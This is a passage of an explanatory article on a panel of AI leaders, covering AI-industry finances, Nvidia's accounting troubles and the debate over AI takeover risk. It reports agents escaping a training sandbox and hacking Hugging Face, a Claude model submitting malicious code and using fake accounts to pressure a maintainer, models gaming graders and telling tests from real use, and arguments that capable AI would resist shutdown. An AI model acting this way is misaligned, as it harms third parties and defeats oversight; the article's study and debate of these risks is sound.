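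On the panel, Huang called the coding tool Cursor "very profitable", but his later remarks leave that in doubt. In a May 2026 interview with the Milken Institute, he said that the gross margins of OpenAI, Anthropic and most AI-native companies had turned "extremely positive" in the previous three to six months, and that Cursor's were now excellent. By that account, margins generally improved at or after the time of the panel. Gross margin also leaves out research and most salaries, so a company with an excellent gross margin can still lose money. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (December 2026) covers its new name. The purchase shows that SpaceX valued Cursor, but a buyer may want a company's product or engineers whether or not the business makes a profit.

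### Nvidia's troubles

Nvidia announced Huang's resignation as chief executive on 12 November 2026. Its board reinstated him on 23 November, while an investigation by independent directors continued.

On 4 December Nvidia missed the deadline for its full quarterly report after finding "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). Its auditor's earlier approval of those controls no longer holds. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is also looking into the company's accounting. None of this shows that the revenue figures are wrong, and a modest correction would not erase a doubling of revenue, but the figures are less certain than a large company's results usually are.

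The same troubles make Nvidia's share price a poor test of whether there was a bubble. *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 25 November Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in value since its October peak, but that nearly $1 trillion of that came after the controversy over Huang began. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8%* (2026) links the fall of 4 December to both the late filing and news that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. That fall is more informative because AMD and Broadcom, which also make AI chips but had no late filing, fell about as far as Nvidia.

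### Spending against earnings

The strongest argument that AI investment is a bubble is that the industry spends far more than its customers pay. At July's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $25 billion a quarter. In the quarter to October, Nvidia's data-centre customers paid it more than four times that, not counting what was spent on buildings, electricity and other companies' chips. Investors and profits from older businesses, such as advertising, cover much of the difference.

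OpenAI is the most exposed. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) reports that its third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion with an adjusted operating margin of −109 per cent, meaning it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Its annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, roughly 20 per cent below its internal forecast. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. That is about fifteen years of revenue at the current rate.

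Nvidia has also invested in some of its own customers, including OpenAI and the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, and critics call these investments circular. Huang replied to the Milken Institute's interviewer that for every dollar Nvidia put into such a company, the company had to raise nine more from others. But he also said that Nvidia's dollar gave the other investors their confidence. If so, those investors are not judging demand independently, and a mistake by Nvidia would spread to everyone who followed it.

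Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter suggests that its growth may be slowing. secwatch.observer notes that the quarter has an extra week. Allowing for that, the forecast implies growth of about 4 per cent, down from 20 per cent the quarter before. Nvidia has often beaten its forecasts, so this one may only be cautious.

Defenders of the spending can fairly reply to the first comparison that chips work for several years, so a quarter's purchases should not have to pay for themselves in a quarter. Google and Meta also use AI to improve search and advertising, and that income is not counted in the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier, and its margin had improved from −150 per cent the quarter before. It held over $130 billion in cash, enough to cover about three years of losses at the latest rate, though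 its computing commitments will probably raise its costs.

OpenAI's two flat months may also be weak evidence about AI as a whole. The 박 report attributes them to a weak reception for GPT-6.2, and notes that Anthropic leads in coding tools and has higher revenue and much smaller losses than OpenAI. Customers who switch suppliers still need GPUs.

The two sides disagree about how fast revenue will grow. If the two companies' combined revenue keeps nearly tripling each year, as OpenAI's did, it will match Nvidia's current data-centre sales in late 2027, about sixteen months after July 2026. If it doubles each year, it will reach that level in the second half of 2028, by which time the industry will have bought many more chips. If it grows at the pace of OpenAI's last two months, it will never reach that level.

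## Whether AI threatens humanity

Murgia did not ask the panel whether AI could cause human extinction or escape human control, and none of the six brought up extinction. Bengio came closest when he explained why ChatGPT had made him change his research. He remembered thinking, "Uh-oh, what are we doing?", according to The Singju Post. He wondered what would happen if people built machines that understood language and had goals nobody controlled, if those machines became smarter than people, or if people abused the power the machines offered.

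Li's turning point came in 2018, when she was chief AI scientist at Google Cloud and saw that AI would affect every person and every industry. She returned to Stanford to help found an institute for "human-centered AI", which she hoped would keep human values at the centre of the technology. None of the other speakers responded to either remark.

King Charles was more direct. He told Huang "I need to talk to you" at the prize ceremony and handed him a letter, which was the King's message to the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to The Independent's *King warns of AI risks as he hands out awards*. Huang told reporters that the King believed in the technology but wanted to remind people that it could be used for good or evil. The King also warned some of the winners that there were "a lot of bad actors around". Bengio shared this worry about people misusing AI, but it was only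 half of his concern.

### Where the six stood in 2025

Two weeks before the panel, Hinton and Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement to 22 October. The signatories want a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which would not cover the AI of 2025. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

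Bengio gave his reasons in the institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He wanted scientists first to work out how to build systems that cannot harm people, whether by pursuing the wrong goals or by being misused. The announcement does not mention LeCun, Li, Huang or Dally, but it names only a small selection of the signatories.

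Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. This criticism is fair, because the signatories agreed on a goal but left open who would decide which systems count, inspect data centres around the world and deal with countries that refused.

Hinton and Bengio had held this position since at least 2023, when they headed the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that LeCun did not sign. In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent.

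LeCun and Huang both criticised Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in 2025. LeCun faulted him for warning about AGI while building the same kind of system, according to The Decoder. Huang told a Paris technology conference in June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and complained that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

Li and Dally have said much less about extinction. After the ceremony Li called AI a "double-edged sword", but the risks she listed were deepfakes, changes to jobs and the decisions that machines make. Earlier that year she had urged governments to base AI policy on science rather than science fiction. But a California advisory group she helped lead concluded in June 2025 that lawmakers should prepare for some dangers before anyone has observed them. Dally's clearest statement dates from 2023, when he told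 a US Senate subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction because people would always decide how much power to give AI.

### Why a capable AI might resist control

Hinton's main argument is that almost any long-term goal would lead an AI that plans well to two subgoals, which he describes as staying alive and getting more control, even if it did not hate people or fear death. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to raise profits over the next ten years. If the agent plans well, it will work out that it cannot raise profits after somebody switches it off, and that it could raise them more with extra money, computers and access. A goal such as curing a disease would lead to the same subgoals. An agent much more capable than its owners might then hide what it was doing, or talk them out of stopping it. In experiments, AI has changed people's minds more than champion debaters did,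 which makes that last possibility easier to believe.

The argument is weaker for agents with small goals. A chess program would win more games if nobody unplugged it, but it evaluates only moves on the board. An agent that has to fix one software bug by lunchtime gains little from taking over the company's servers. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on whether developers end up with systems whose goals extend into the distant future.

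Hinton and Bengio reply that companies are lengthening their agents' tasks as fast as they can, because long tasks are worth more, and that training may produce goals that nobody chose. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, explained the second point at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. For a capable enough model, the surest way to a high score might be to control whoever does the grading.

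Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Taking over the world is much harder than gaming a test, though, and Christiano's three-year timeline depends on how quickly models could progress from one to the other.

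### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's remedy is to build very capable AI that has no goals. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, to work on this. BetaKit mentions it in its report on the Statement, *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Bengio and his colleagues had already described the design, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part proposes theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system does not act on its answers or try to bring about any outcome.

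Such a system could check what other AIs want to do. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm under each theory, weights each estimate by how likely the theory is, and adds them up:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose the Scientist AI assigns a 90 per cent probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and a 10 per cent probability to a theory on which the chance is 20 per cent. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 per cent. With a limit of 1 per cent, the Scientist AI would block the action, but a system that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

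The idea still requires people to define "harm" well enough for a machine to estimate it. A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent, since anyone can ask it which action would make them richest, take that action and ask again. And companies that make money from agents have little reason to wait for a slower, more cautious system. The idea looks more promising as a check on agents than as a replacement for them. Bengio thinks such a check will work, and he told Fortune in January 2026 that this research had made him much more optimistic.

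In February, Bengio's international expert group also published its second full report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with contributions from over 100 experts. The report concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own. It also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed. The first finding is more dated, because much stronger models have come out since.

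### LeCun's safe objectives

LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover are wrong about both present and future systems. In Seoul in October 2026, he called the idea science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that today's systems mostly reproduce what people already know, except in mathematics and software, and that developers can adjust LLMs to keep them from giving dangerous answers. He expects AI to improve gradually and in many fields, so he thinks no all-powerful system will appear overnight.

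The exceptions matter a lot, because an AI would need software skills to break into computers or help design its successor. Gradual progress would give people time to notice and fix problems, which is a good reason to doubt the most sudden scenarios. But at METR's latest doubling rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, which is less time than governments usually take to pass a law.

LeCun also can't rely for long on AI being too limited to be dangerous, because he is trying to remove the limits. His company's world models are meant for planning, and Hinton worries about systems that plan well. LeCun's case therefore depends on designing such systems safely.

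He proposed a way of doing this in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system compares possible plans, as V-JEPA 2 later did, and carries out the one with the lowest total penalty. Designers write some of the penalties, and the system cannot change them. A kitchen robot might get a small penalty for every second it takes to bring a knife and an enormous one if the blade comes close to a person, so it would go round the person even if that took longer. In August 2025 LeCun suggested two such guardrails for AI in general, submission to humans and empathy.

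This has an advantage over training an LLM to behave well, because the system applies the rules to every plan it considers. But nobody knows how to measure empathy the way a robot can measure the distance from a blade to a hand. If the written objective differs even slightly from what people want, a powerful planner will tend to find the plans where the difference is largest, because those plans score well. LeCun's world models also leave out details they cannot predict, and some of those details might matter to the person in the kitchen. He and Bengio face much the same problem, since both need a machine to recognise harm.

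### Huang's zero per cent

The argument became much more public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote online that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei published an essay about the dangers, and other leading labs backed it. President Trump called such fears a hoax. On 15 September, Huang said at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, that researchers had made up their extinction percentages, according to 龙's *黄仁勋发声*. A few days later, he told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

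Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presents the 0% estimate as a hardening of Huang's position, since weeks earlier he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. But at the summit, Huang also described slowing down as something labs could choose to do if they had lost control. His 0% estimate also covered only the period up to 2030. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, agrees that AI will not kill everyone by then, but adds in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that many other risks are real.

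Huang is right that nobody has data from which to calculate a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is a judgment, and other experts give very different numbers. But nobody has data that give zero either. Huang's evidence was a list of failed predictions about AI:

- AI would replace radiologists within five years.
- AI would write 90 per cent of code within a year.
- Half of entry-level jobs would disappear within months.
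- Half of white-collar jobs would disappear the following year.
- GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, was too dangerous to release.
- Meta's Llama 3 was too dangerous to release.

Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. That prediction was wrong, which is a reason to trust his timelines less.

However, even an unbroken record of failed predictions does not imply that the next one has zero chance of being right. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such records, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s successes in n attempts. Six failures give 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, and it would take 99 failures in a row to bring the estimate below 1 per cent. Extinction has little to do with radiologists and is a much stronger claim than any on the list, so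 the 12.5 per cent is not an estimate of its risk. But Huang would need another argument to get from this record to zero. Past warnings of extinction are even less useful as evidence, because if one had been correct, nobody would have survived to record it.

Some of the failures were also only a matter of timing. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by then.

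Huang's better argument is that safety is ordinary engineering. He told the summit that a company can safely use AI to improve AI internally, as long as it tests the product before release. After an accident, engineers should find the cause and make sure it cannot happen again. He also supports independent evaluators, similar to financial auditors, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026). Aviation became safe this way, but the method worked because people were still there to study each crash. It would not help with the kind of accident that Bengio and Hinton fear, which would leave nobody able to fix anything.

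Huang suspects the people giving these warnings of "ulterior reasons" and says that anyone who expects AI to end civilisation should stop working on it. This is awkward for Amodei, who could only answer that others would build it anyway. It hardly applies to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since, or to Bengio, who changed his research because of the risk.

### The King and the Pope

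On 17 September, between Huang's two interviews, the King brought about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers to Dumfries House in Scotland. Huang was on the guest list, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, and Nvidia sent at least one representative. Although a royal official had said beforehand that the King would not offer his own views, he told the guests that people wanted reassurance "that we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls", as Stan (2026) reports in *We will not lose control of our destiny*. The year before, according to Huang, the King had talked about good and evil uses of AI. The guests discussed whether shared principles could guide the use of AI, but the executives made no public commitments.

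Pope Leo XIV challenged Huang on 28 September without naming him. He told reporters that experts' concerns about AI were not "fake news", according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). He had read that the head of Nvidia was proposing guardrails for AI, and remarked that the same man wanted no limits and no government regulation. This was not quite fair, because Huang opposes new laws written specially for AI but wants courts and regulators to apply existing laws to AI companies.

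Huang answered politely that the Pope was "asking all the right questions" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang responds to Pope Leo's AI safety criticism*). But he added that engineers should deal with incidents that have happened, as opposed to hypothetical ones. Li's California group had taken the opposite view, and it had the better argument for a risk that might be irreversible.

### How the two sides read a real incident

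Several real incidents had occurred by then. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other computers, and hacked the AI website Hugging Face. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*, Nolan (2026) reports that Huang thinks better containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far, and that AI is "completely in our control". Huang compares agents to websites, which could infect a computer with a virus until browsers began to isolate them.

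LeCun agrees, telling Fortune that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" but that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, also reports that LeCun is not worried "at all" about extinction. The "zero concerns" in the headline referred to incidents like this one.

The Hugging Face case shows a limit of Huang's advice to test products before release, because the agents escaped during training. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reveals more about the models themselves. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and described its investigation in *Investigating alignment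 failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

Huang and LeCun's explanation fits part of this. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and a sealed container would have stopped the attack. But containment is harder in ordinary use, because people want agents that can read their email, change their code and spend their money.

When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This casts doubt on LeCun's suggestion that developers can adjust LLMs to avoid dangerous answers, since this model could answer correctly and still act harmfully.

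The incident is much weaker evidence of a coming takeover. The model seems to have been trying to finish its task, not to survive or gain power, although Hinton's argument also begins with a system that will do almost anything to reach its goal. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, as Huang would expect if engineers learn from their mistakes. But their output also identified the replays as tests more often, so they might behave worse when they treat an attack as real.
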